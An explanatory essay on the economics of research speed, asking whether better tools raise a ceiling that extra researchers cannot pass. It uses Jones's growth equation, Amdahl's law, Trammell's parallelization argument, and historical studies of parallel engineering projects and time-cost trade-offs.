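# When a better tool speeds research more than extra researchers: technology and research inputs as gross complements

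## What the claim says, and the growth model it disputes

Growth economists treat research as a form of production that uses researchers, equipment and existing knowledge to produce new knowledge. Their standard models allow progress at any speed if enough researchers work at once. The opposing claim is that extra researchers and equipment speed progress only up to a maximum, and that raising this maximum requires better tools.

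For example, suppose a bakery is developing new recipes. Each loaf takes four hours to mix, prove, bake and taste, and each new recipe builds on the results of the last round. Extra bakers can test more variants at once, so the bakery learns more from each round. But only two rounds fit into an eight-hour day, whether the bakery employs ten bakers or a thousand. If a faster yeast and a hotter oven cut the time per loaf to two hours, four rounds fit into the same day.

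Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, has argued for the claim, against the standard growth models, on Epoch AI's podcast in 2025 and later in print. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes those models as assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. On the podcast, Trammell called the alternative "gross complementarity" between technology and research inputs.

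### Gross complements

Research inputs (R) are the people, AI systems, equipment and computing power devoted to research at a given time. Technology (A) is the stock of methods, tools and knowledge available at that time. The design of an oven belongs to A, and the number of ovens in the bakery belongs to R. Charles I. Jones, the Stanford economist who built the standard model, gives a similar example in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to invent the spreadsheet program only once.

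The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs, divided by the percentage change in the rate at which a producer can swap one for the other without losing output. A high value means the inputs are easy to swap. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

The value one is a dividing line. Take the usual textbook function for output Y from two inputs X and Z, with equal weights and a constant elasticity σ:

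Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = ½ the exponent ρ is −1, and the function simplifies to 2XZ/(X + Z). Hold Z at 1. Then X = 1 gives an output of 1, X = 10 gives 1.82, X = 100 gives 1.98, and no quantity of X ever gives 2. Doubling Z doubles that limit to 4. At σ = 1, by contrast, the function becomes the square root of X times Z, and enough X yields any output at all. Growth economists call two inputs gross complements when their elasticity is below one, which is the range in which such a limit exists. (Usage varies slightly at the border: Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, count a value of exactly one as "weakly" complementary.)

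In consumer theory, the term has a different definition: two goods are gross complements if a rise in the price of one reduces how much people buy of the other, as more expensive printers might reduce sales of ink. The two definitions agree for a consumer with a fixed budget and preferences of the constant-elasticity form above, but they can differ in other cases. Only the production definition matters for research.

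An elasticity of substitution (σ) below one guarantees a limit, but the limit may be high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which computing power can do a share α of the tasks and only the L human researchers can do the rest. As computing power grows without bound, research capacity approaches L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). If machines can do half the tasks and σ is ½, the limit is four times what the humans could do alone. At σ = 0.8 it is 32 times. If better technology lets machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit at σ = ½ rises from 4 to 100 times. So a forecaster learns rather little from knowing only that the inputs are gross complements. They also need to know how high the ceiling is (the fastest progress that unlimited research inputs could achieve with today's technology) and how quickly new tools raise it.

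### Jones's equation

Jones built the standard model to repair a failed prediction. In several growth models of the early 1990s, the percentage growth rate of technology rose in step with the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version. In the notation used here it is:

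dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of research.
- R is research inputs, in most versions simply the number of researchers.
- λ is the exponent for "stepping on toes". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes the effect to duplication and trouble with coordination: twice as many researchers at the same time achieve less than twice as much. At λ = 1 the effect is absent.
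- β is the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. The larger it is, the more each advance slows the next one in percentage terms.

The exponent on A reflects the net effect of past discoveries on research. They help later researchers but also use up the easy finds, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish. When β lies between zero and one, each researcher adds more to A per year as A grows, but the addition is a smaller percentage of A. When β exceeds one, the absolute additions shrink too.

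The evidence that β is above zero is strong. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising while output per researcher was falling across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Maintaining that pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Assuming λ = 1, Jones estimates that β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

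This slowdown happens over time, as A rises, whereas a ceiling would limit the speed of progress at a single moment, with A fixed. At any such moment, the speed of progress in Jones's equation is proportional to R^λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in research inputs makes progress ten times as fast, and a millionfold rise makes it a thousand times as fast. Returns diminish severely, since the millionfold rise yields a thousandth as much speed per researcher. But every doubling of R still raises the speed by about 41%, so enough researchers could reach any speed. For β below one, this is the borderline case described above, in which the elasticity between R and A is exactly one (economists call the form Cobb–Douglas) and more researchers can always make up for a shortage of technology.

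*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) derives a square-root law from a plausible account of how researchers work. A researcher at the frontier makes an advance, and one who is behind must first spend a turn catching up. Each advance leaves everyone except its discoverer behind, so larger communities spend a larger share of their turns catching up. With N researchers, the frontier moves at a speed of about √(2N/π), which is 8 for a hundred researchers and 80 for ten thousand. Keeping up with colleagues is therefore enough to produce steep diminishing returns, but not a ceiling, because the model has no minimum time between advances. If every advance took at least a week, the frontier could move at most 52 times a year, whatever N was.

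λ might also change with R. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Jones's equation with λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, but it also raises the possibility that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would take the most easily divided tasks first, and that each further task would be harder to divide. λ would then fall as R grew. That makes a ceiling possible without making it certain: if speed rose with the logarithm of R, λ would sink toward zero and speed would still have no upper limit.

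History mostly can't settle the matter. For technology to grow at a steady percentage rate in Jones's equation, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so a long record of steady growth pins down only the ratio λ/β. Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole, but Trammell and Korinek point out that both exponents could be high or both could be very low. For example, λ = 1 and β = 3 fit the same steady past as well as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.9. Yet after a sudden hundredfold increase in research inputs, progress would be a hundred times as fast with the first pair and four times as fast with the second. The record also doesn't rule out a ceiling that research inputs have never come near.

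### A formula with a ceiling

The simplest formula that does have a ceiling comes from computing. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up when n processors, or n workers, share a job:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that workers can do at the same time, and 1 − p is the serial share, which must be done step by step. If the whole job takes one worker one day, then n workers finish the shared part in p/n of a day and still spend 1 − p of a day on the rest. If 10% of the work is serial, adding workers can never make the job more than ten times faster, because the serial tenth of a day remains. The speed-up falls short of the number of workers well before that limit. Vivek Kale's 2019 book *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* gives the example of a program that is 99% parallel but runs only about 50 times faster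 on 100 machines.

| Workers, as a multiple of the starting number | Speed in Jones's equation, λ = 0.5 | Speed under Amdahl's law, 10% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | just under 10 |

The formula with the ceiling gives the higher figure until the team has grown 81-fold. Someone who had only seen a team grow a hundredfold could easily mistake one curve for the other, and their prediction for a millionfold increase would then be off by a factor of a hundred.

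Amdahl's law also meets the exact definition of gross complements. If a new tool speeds up the serial part by a factor s, the formula becomes 1/((1 − p)/s + p/n), which is the textbook function from earlier with unequal weights and an elasticity of one half between s and n. The ceiling becomes s/(1 − p). A tool that makes the serial steps twice as fast therefore raises the ceiling from ten to twenty, as does one that turns half of the serial work into parallel work.

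Several writers have applied Amdahl's law to science. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses it to examine a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that must come in order, research can speed up at most about tenfold, which would compress the century into ten years. Five years would need a serial share of 5%. Both shares are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, considers a harsher case, in which AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster but the whole gets done only about 65% faster. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because it assumes that the bottlenecks stay as they are. This assumption weakens any long forecast from Amdahl's law, since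 p describes one way of organising the work with one set of tools, and research regularly changes both.

### Three reasons for slow research

Research can be slow simply because it has too few inputs. A bakery with two bakers and a long list of untried recipes would get through them faster with a third baker. Jones's equation describes this situation well, and the situation could be common even if the claim about ceilings is true.

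Or the research may be at or near a limit that better tools can raise. If bakers are idle while the dough rises, hiring more of them does almost nothing, but a faster yeast helps at once.

Or there may be a hard cap, a limit on speed that no available or foreseeable technology removes. For example, learning whether a loaf keeps for a month seems to require waiting a month. But calling something a hard cap is always partly a judgement about future tools. If a chemist could reliably predict staleness from changes on the first day, the month would turn out to have been a ceiling rather than a hard cap.

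A long chain of dependent steps creates a hard cap only if the steps also have a minimum duration that nobody knows how to reduce. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, such as physical simulation and mathematical reasoning, are "inherently serial", meaning that their steps depend on one another in a way that adding parallel processors cannot efficiently get around. Even in these problems, a faster processor shortens every step.

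The ideal way to tell a shortage from a ceiling is to hold the tools fixed, add a lot more people and equipment, and see whether progress speeds up. A new tool's success isn't enough to show a ceiling, because in Jones's equation with λ = 0.5, a tool that doubles δ increases speed as much as quadrupling R, and that equation has no ceiling. Evidence for a ceiling has to include some sign that extra inputs had nearly stopped helping before the tool arrived. A limit is a ceiling rather than a hard cap if a tool has since shortened the wait, or plausibly could. The cases below, from a robot factory to AI training runs, are sorted by these two tests into shortages, ceilings and hard caps, and a single case can contain more than one.

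## The robot factory: the argument for a ceiling and a model of it

Trammell's argument starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. If a company builds an exact copy of its robot factory, with the same machines, staff and supplies, it can make at least twice as many robots, since the copy can do whatever the original does. An exact copy of a research team may not double the discoveries, since both teams might design the same gripper in the same month, and a second set of drawings for it is worth almost nothing. Economists call designs nonrival because any number of factories can use the same design at once, which isn't possible with a welding machine.

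So a second team helps only if it does something different from the first. People have to be able to divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

Duplication doesn't by itself establish a ceiling, because λ in Jones's equation already allows for it. If the second team repeats half of what the first team finds, λ is about 0.6, and enough researchers could still achieve any speed of research.

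### Ten minutes in a robot factory

Trammell imagines trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory, meaning how quickly or cheaply it can make each robot. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, using today's tools, they will not double the factory's productivity within ten minutes. They have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

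On Epoch AI's podcast in October 2025, Trammell gave an earlier version of the argument, in which engineers and management scientists have five minutes to improve an assembly line. Each extra person speeds up progress, but as their number goes to infinity, the progress they can make in that time "just hits a ceiling".

Some invented numbers help to show where the ceiling comes from. Suppose each round of changes raises the factory's productivity by 6%, so that twelve rounds double it. With a hundred engineers, a round takes a month, of which three weeks go on designing the changes and one week on installing them and running the line for long enough to measure the effect. The doubling takes a year. More engineers can shorten the design work, perhaps to almost nothing, but the week on the line remains. Twelve rounds then take at least twelve weeks. (A larger team might also find better changes,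 so that fewer rounds are enough, but each round would still take a week.)

In Jones's equation, by contrast, the time a team needs for a given improvement is proportional to 1/R^λ. Ten minutes is 1/52,560 of a year. If a hundred engineers need a year to double the factory's productivity, then at λ = ¾ about 197 million engineers could double it in ten minutes. At λ = ½ it would take 276 billion, which is more than thirty times the world's population. Almost nobody would believe that either group could do it.

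With a good enough simulator of the line, the engineers could try many changes at once on computers and install only the best ones. If a day of simulation replaced nine of the twelve rounds, the minimum would fall from twelve weeks to about three. The ceiling depends on the tools available at the time, which is why Trammell says that the argument "does not necessarily imply a hard physical limit". With better tools, including better robots, engineers might one day redesign and rebuild the whole factory much faster.

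Engineers don't need a simulator to run tests at the same time, though, because a company with a hundred identical lines could try a hundred changes in the same week. Lines used for experiments are equipment, which is part of R, so some of the delay in the story could come from an ordinary shortage of inputs. Extra lines can't help where one round depends on the result of another. If the best conveyor speed depends on the gripper, and it isn't practical to try every combination, the engineers have to choose the gripper first. The factory example supports a ceiling only to the extent that the rounds depend on each other in this way.

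On the podcast, Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher interviewing Trammell, suggested that a trillion copies of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not make AI algorithms improve arbitrarily fast. Trammell answered that this was a slightly different case, because GPT-3 can't do AI research on its own. A trillion copies of a worker who lacks an essential skill will fail even if the work can be divided perfectly among them. The closer comparison is a mixed team of people and GPT-3, where adding more of both would still not give unlimited speed.

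### Parallelization technology

Trammell proposes adding parallelization technology (P) to the growth models. P is the set of tools and methods that let people divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and recombine the results. Examples include the simulator and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research inputs (E), the part of the research inputs that adds to progress, then depend on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or P.

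P must address two separate obstacles, serial depth and coordination. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Coordination requires people to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves over the promising directions. On the Epoch AI podcast, Trammell mainly emphasized coordination. Communication between human brains is slow, and people on a large project only faintly understand their part in it. Language, writing and the internet all made coordination easier.

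Leaving P out of a model could bias a forecast in either direction. If research inputs grow faster than people's ability to organise them, Jones's equation predicts too much progress. But if poor coordination has been slowing research, a technology that improves coordination unusually fast would produce more progress than the equation predicts. Trammell's example on the podcast is an artificial mind that grows to four times its size, where a human organisation would have had to hire four people and get them to understand each other. A constant λ, which applies the same penalty to every expansion, would then predict too little progress. For this reason Trammell doesn't think Jones's equation works even as an upper bound, but would keep it for forecasts that stay close to past experience.

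Trammell also thinks that a lack of research inputs has usually been the more important bottleneck historically, though the essay doesn't back this judgement with data. If it is correct, R has mostly stayed below P, which would help explain why models without P have fitted the past reasonably well.

### A formula for the ceiling

A simple formula can illustrate how R and P interact:

E = 1/(1/R + 1/P)

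We measure research inputs in units that each complete one step of research a year when nothing holds them up. With R = 900, the work in each step takes 1/900 of a year, or about 10 hours. We assume each step also involves waiting and coordination that extra researchers can't shorten. With today's tools, this takes 1/100 of a year, or about 88 hours, so P = 100. Each step therefore takes about 97 hours in total, and the project completes 90 steps a year.

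Doubling the research inputs to 1,800 halves the 10 hours of work but leaves the 88 hours unchanged, so E rises from 90 to 94.7. Doubling P to 200 instead halves the 88 hours, and E rises to 163.6. With P still at 100 and unlimited research inputs, the work would take no time and E would approach 100, so P is the ceiling on E.

This is Amdahl's law in another notation, and the elasticity of substitution between R and P is again one half. The formula also gives an exact rule for when the better tool wins. Rewrite it as E = RP/(R + P), and compare multiplying R by some number k with multiplying P by the same k:

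- k times the research inputs gives kRP/(kR + P)
- k times the parallelization technology gives kRP/(R + kP)

The numerators are the same, so the result with the smaller denominator is larger. For any k above one, R + kP is smaller than kR + P exactly when (k − 1)P is smaller than (k − 1)R, which means R > P. The better tool therefore speeds research more than the extra inputs do when research inputs exceed the ceiling, and less when they fall short of it.

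The rule compares equal percentage improvements, which may have very different costs. At R = 900 and P = 100, a 1% improvement in P raises E by about 0.9%, and a 1% increase in R raises it by about 0.1%. A research manager should therefore prefer the tool if it costs less than nine times as much as the extra staff and equipment. If R were only twice P, the tool would have to cost less than twice as much.

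Trammell's phrase "whichever is scarcer" suggests an even stricter formula, E = min(R, P), in which E simply equals the smaller of the two. The elasticity of substitution is then zero. Here is how the two formulas compare, first for a project with far more inputs than its tools can use and then for a project that is short of inputs:

| | E = 1/(1/R + 1/P) | E = min(R, P) |
|---|---|---|
| R = 900, P = 100 | 90 | 100 |
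| the same with R doubled | 94.7 | 100 |
| the same with P doubled | 163.6 | 200 |
| R = 50, P = 100 | 33.3 | 50 |
| the same with R doubled | 50 | 100 |
| the same with P doubled | 40 | 50 |

Both formulas have the same ceiling and give the same rule for choosing between tools and inputs. Under the strict formula, a research manager would see every new researcher be fully productive until R reaches 100, after which the next one adds nothing. Under the smooth formula, the manager would see some effort wasted from the start and the losses build up gradually. Real projects probably look more like the smooth version, since some parts run out of divisible work before others do.

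In both formulas E can never exceed R, so better tools for dividing work are useless without anyone to do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a related result, that total research capacity can never exceed the combined supply of human and automated labour. In that model, more capable AI raises the limit but doesn't add any of the labour that would bring research closer to it.

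To get from E to the speed of progress, one can put E in place of R in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

At λ = ½, doubling the research inputs from 900 to 1,800 then makes progress 2.6% faster, and doubling P makes it 35% faster. The ranking is the same as before because E^λ always rises with E. But anyone who uses this version should be careful about where λ comes from. Economists who estimate λ from projects that were already near their ceilings will find a low value, and if they then add P to the equation as well, they count the same losses twice. (How P and R grow over time is a separate matter, and it decides what a ceiling does to long-run forecasts.)

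### What a better tool can do

Some tools only make an input cheaper. A laboratory can read twice as much DNA by buying a sequencing machine that works twice as fast or by buying a second machine of the old kind. The faster machine may save enough money to transform the field, but it has the same effect as a larger budget, so in the formula it raises R rather than P.

Other tools let more people or machines work usefully at once. The factory simulator does this, and so does software that lets hundreds of programmers edit one program without overwriting each other's changes. More units of the old tool would not have had this effect. For example, doubling an office's typewriters would not help its staff edit one document together.

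A tool can also shorten a step that later work has to wait for. A faster-setting glue, for instance, would let the factory's engineers start each test sooner. Trammell gives the example of computer chips, where having more of them lets researchers run more streams of experiments side by side, but only faster chips shorten each stream. In the formula, shortening a step and dividing the work better both raise P. But once people have divided all the work they can, a chain of dependent steps remains, and the only further gains come from shortening those steps or making a discovery that renders some of them unnecessary.

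A practical test is whether more units of the old tool could have produced the same result. The answer can vary with the use, even for the same machine. If a new sequencing machine finishes a run in one day instead of three, three old machines could read as much DNA per week. But a biologist who needs the result to choose the next experiment would still wait two days longer with the old machines, however many the lab had.

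### Researchers and their equipment

Economists have measured a different complementarity, between researchers and their equipment. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how easily one can replace the other in American research between 1968 and 2019. They measured research output by new patent applications, and labour by work in scientific, engineering, computing and health occupations. They measured equipment and other research capital by adding up past investment, assuming the stock loses 15% of its value each year.

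The preferred estimates of the elasticity of substitution are 0.793 and 0.760. Both are clearly below one, so researchers and equipment are gross complements. The result depends quite heavily on how the model treats changes in productivity. Simpler versions gave estimates from 0.74 to 2.5, none of which differed significantly from one at the 5% level. The preferred versions let the productivity of equipment rise and fall in a long wave, and they fit the data much better.

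Growiec and colleagues conclude that researchers have been short of equipment, and that this shortage could explain much of what other economists read as ideas getting harder to find. They suggest subsidising modern research equipment rather than necessarily hiring more researchers. Their argument differs from the similar-sounding claim that a better tool can do more than extra staff, because R includes the number of telescopes as well as the number of astronomers. In this model, doubling both doubles the output of patents, so there is no ceiling on research inputs as a whole, only a limit on what one kind of input can do without the other.

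The model can't separate better tools from more tools either. It multiplies the quantity of equipment by its productivity, and only the product matters, so doubling the number of telescopes has the same effect as making every telescope twice as productive. An estimate from the model therefore can't support the idea that a better tool does something that more units of the old one could not.

Taken literally, the estimated version with an elasticity of 0.793 implies that unlimited researchers with a fixed amount of equipment would produce about 67 times the average output of the period. The version with 0.760, which also gives equipment a somewhat larger weight, implies a limit of about 16 times. Both figures are enormous extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of four even though the two versions fit the data almost equally well. The limit hardly matters for more modest changes. The first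 version predicts that ten times as many researchers would produce 3.9 times as many patents, while a formula with the same weights and an elasticity of one, which has no limit, predicts 4.6 times as many.

### Bottlenecks between research tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models another limit. He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones of the growth equation. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks. Machines do a share γ of them and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible.

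A negative parameter, θ, determines how much a weak task holds back the others. At θ = −1 the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, as in Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study of research teams that estimated θ at about −1 for the median scientific or technological field. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, and tasks that people and machines share could behave differently.

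At θ = −1, the model's formula for progress per dollar is proportional to:

1/(γ·√m + (1 − γ)·√h)²

Here m is what it costs to have a machine do a unit of work on one of its tasks, and h is what it costs to have a person do a unit of work. Suppose machines do half the tasks, and set h at 1. Machines that cost as much as people (m = 1) are only just worth using, and the formula gives 1/(½ + ½)² = 1. As machines improve, m falls:

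| Cost of machine work relative to human work | Progress per dollar | Further gain if machine work became free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 times |
| 1/4 | 1.78 | 2.25 times |
| 1/100 | 3.31 | 1.21 times |
| 0 | 4 | none |

So even infinitely good machines can't raise progress more than fourfold, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. The middle rows show that the remaining gain is usually smaller. It equals 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of the research budget that goes to machines. At a machine cost of ¼ that share is one third, which is roughly the share of research spending that doesn't go on labour in rich countries. (Much of that spending is on buildings and materials, though, so the share for machines alone is lower.)

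This limit rises as machines take over more human tasks. If machines became infinitely good and also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress could be up to 4 times as fast as in the case with a machine cost of ¼. If they took over nine tenths, it could be up to 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones concludes that the share of tasks that machines do matters more than how good they are at a few. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

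But progress in this model is proportional to the budget, without limit. A laboratory with twice the money buys twice as much work on every task and makes progress twice as fast. In the example above, quadrupling the budget achieves at least as much as making the machines infinitely good. This reverses the result for R = 900 and P = 100, where a better tool far outperformed extra inputs. The results differ because the task model assumes that a second, identical set of researchers and machines contributes as much as the first, which Trammell denies in the argument about copied teams.

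Both models can still be useful, because they apply to different situations. When R is much smaller than P, E is almost exactly proportional to R. For example, with P = 100, raising R from 1 to 2 raises E from 0.99 to 1.96. A small laboratory deciding how to spend a modest grant may well be in this position, and the task model would then describe its choices well.

| Model | What grows | What stays fixed | Result |
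|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with R and P | all research inputs | tools for dividing the work | speed levels off at a ceiling |
| Growiec and colleagues | researchers | equipment | output levels off, but more equipment raises the limit |
| Benjamin Jones | quality of machines | the budget and the tasks people do | the gain levels off, but a larger budget has no limit |

### Whether the ceiling matters at realistic scales

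The ten-minute deadline is a good reason to think that some ceiling exists, and so that Jones's equation must fail for large enough R, but it gives almost no information about how large R must be. On the figures above, the equation's absurd prediction was for a team of 197 million engineers. A company choosing between a hundred engineers and three hundred could accept the whole argument and still use the equation quite safely.

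Such a short deadline also makes a delay look like a limit on speed. Suppose there are a thousand possible improvements to the factory, each independent of the others and each taking a month. No team could finish any of them in ten minutes, but a large enough team could finish all thousand within the month, or a million if there were that many. The minimum time delays the first result, but it doesn't cap the number of results per month. A lasting ceiling also requires the supply of independent improvements to run out, so that engineers have to wait for one set of results before starting on the next. This seems likely for a single factory, where everything passes along the same line, but it is less obvious for a whole economy, which has a huge number of separate projects.

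A ceiling matters only if research inputs bring progress close to it. In the factory with monthly rounds, the week-long tests set a ceiling of 52 rounds a year. More engineers could therefore make progress up to about four times as fast before the tests prevented any further gain. If the company already had enough engineers to manage 45 rounds a year, a simulator would be a much better purchase than more engineers.

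The elasticity of substitution matters as well as the height of the ceiling. With an elasticity of one half and P = 100, it takes 900 units of research inputs to reach 90% of the ceiling. If the elasticity between R and P were three quarters, close to what Growiec and colleagues found for the separate case of researchers and equipment, 900 units would reach only 31% of the ceiling, and reaching 90% would take about 2.2 million. Better tools would still help more than extra inputs at R = 900, but extra inputs would keep helping noticeably for a very long time. Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity between R and P.

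In real data, too, Jones's equation and a formula with a ceiling can be hard to tell apart. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs in the cloud, gave an AI agent 16 graphics processors (GPUs) and had it improve the training program of a small neural network. The agent tested 10 to 13 changes at a time. It took about 8 hours to reach a result that a one-at-a-time search would have reached in about 72 hours, so 16 times the equipment gave 9 times the speed. The 72-hour figure comes from a simulation, and SkyPilot has an interest in showing that more processors help, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

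Jones's equation fits this result with λ = 0.79. The formula for E fits it equally well, with a ceiling of about 19 times the speed of a single processor. For 1,600 processors, Jones's equation predicts a speed-up of about 346 times, and the formula for E predicts about 19 times.

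## Engineering projects: how far money and staff can shorten them

In the late 1950s the US Air Force was willing to pay more to get new aircraft and missiles sooner, so economists began to study how much extra spending could shorten development. They mostly looked at single projects. If a project's duration stopped falling no matter how much managers spent, that would suggest a limit on how fast it could be done rather than a shortage of inputs.

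### Building several prototypes at once

RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, had concluded that paying for rival designs can be efficient in the early, cheap stages of a programme. Nelson (1959) turned this advice into a mathematical model in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. Developing rival designs in parallel looked most attractive when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design would work best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

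Nelson later illustrated the idea with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) reworked the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it finishes a good design if any of them reveals one.

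| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Ten at once | $150 million | 40.2 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it makes the expensive outcome less likely. From the third onwards, each extra prototype costs more than it saves. With n prototypes at once, the expected time is 40 + 30·0.6^n months. Extra prototypes reduce only the expected delay from bad luck, so the expected time can't fall below 40 months, with 20 for the prototypes and 20 to finish a good design.

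Suppose a new way of making airframes halved the time each prototype takes. Working on two prototypes at once would then lead to a finished aircraft in 40.8 months, while the old method would need seven at once to finish that soon. Three would cut the time to 36.5 months, which the old method could not match with any number of prototypes.

### Why trying things in sequence is cheaper

In the last row of the table, the Air Force builds a second prototype only if the first disappoints, and a third only if the second does too. This saves $7.6 million compared with building two at once, but takes about 15 months longer.

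Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied this choice more generally. In one example, engineers have ten possible approaches to a problem. Each has a 20% chance of success, costs an amount M and takes exactly one period. Together they give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, whatever the schedule. The model gives these expected times and costs, where the work ends at the first success or after ten failures:

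| Schedule | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.46 periods | 4.46M |
| Two at a time | 2.48 periods | 4.96M |
| Five at a time | 1.33 periods | 6.64M |
| All ten at once | 1 period | 10M |

Going from one attempt at a time to two saves about two periods and costs 0.5M, while going from five to ten saves a third of a period and costs 3.4M. The model assumes the minimum of one period, so it can't be evidence that real projects have a minimum. But it does explain why speed becomes so expensive. When engineers run more attempts at once, they pay for more attempts that an early success would have made unnecessary.

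Testing in sequence takes even fewer tests when each result guides the next test. Suppose an engineer has to find a break in a cable made of 1,024 segments. Testing at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the faulty half, and so on, takes ten tests in a row. A team that had to find the break in a single round would need to test all 1,023 joints at once. With two rounds it would need 62 tests, because 31 tests narrow the break down to a stretch of 32 segments and another 31 locate it. Extra equipment can shorten the wait, but finishing in one round takes about a hundred times as many tests as testing one joint at a time.

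There is some evidence from outside engineering that people learn less from experience they gain in a hurry. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that British fertility clinics which built up experience faster had lower success rates. (Clinics that grew quickly may also have differed in other ways.)

Teams working in parallel can also exchange ideas, and if several succeed, the customer can pick the best. But Scherer warned that teams within one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour, so ten teams may be trying only two or three different approaches.

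How many approaches to run at once depends mainly on what an early finish is worth. When the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, it initially backed five ways of producing the material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. For less urgent projects, it is usually better to run some approaches at once and others later. In Scherer's calculations for approaches with a 1% chance of success, spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but a third or fourth round added little.

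### What real projects cost to hurry

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the best-known attempt to measure these curves. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) asked how much sooner firms could have brought new products to market by spending more. They obtained time–cost curves for 29 product innovations, relying on managers' estimates of what other schedules would have cost because no firm develops the same product twice at different speeds.

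A companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), examined why some projects were more expensive to hurry than others. Mansfield later summarised the results in a chapter of *Technological Innovation* (1975), by Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues. Saving time seemed to cost money, and the amount depended on the firm's size and on how far the project was meant to advance the state of the art. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) found something similar in 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology. Hurrying raised costs by a larger percentage in big projects and in those using technology not yet commercialised.

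The formula usually associated with Mansfield's curves is:

cost = V·exp(φ/(t/α − 1))

Here t is the project's duration, α is the shortest possible duration, V is the cost with no hurry at all, and φ determines how early the cost starts to climb. For example, at φ = 0.1:

| Duration, as a multiple of the minimum | Cost, as a multiple of V |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.05 | 7.4 |
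| 1.01 | 22,000 |

A manager whose project is scheduled to take twice the minimum possible time can shorten it by a quarter for about 10% more money. If the schedule is already within 10% of the minimum, the manager can hardly shorten it at an acceptable cost.

In Jones's equation with λ = ½, halving a project's duration doubles its cost, however short the project already is, because it takes four times the staff for half as long. This curve is quite close to the formula above until the duration nears the minimum, where the two differ greatly. Shortening a project from twice the minimum duration to 1.1 times the minimum raises the cost 1.8-fold in Jones's equation and 2.5-fold in the formula above. Shortening it to 1.01 times the minimum roughly doubles the cost in Jones's equation but multiplies it by about 20,000 in the formula above.

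The curves are weak evidence of a ceiling because the formula assumes a minimum duration. Fitting it to a project will produce a value for α whether or not the project has a real minimum. Data from close to the supposed minimum could show whether it is real, but managers know least about that part of the curve because almost nobody runs a project at 1.01 times its minimum duration.

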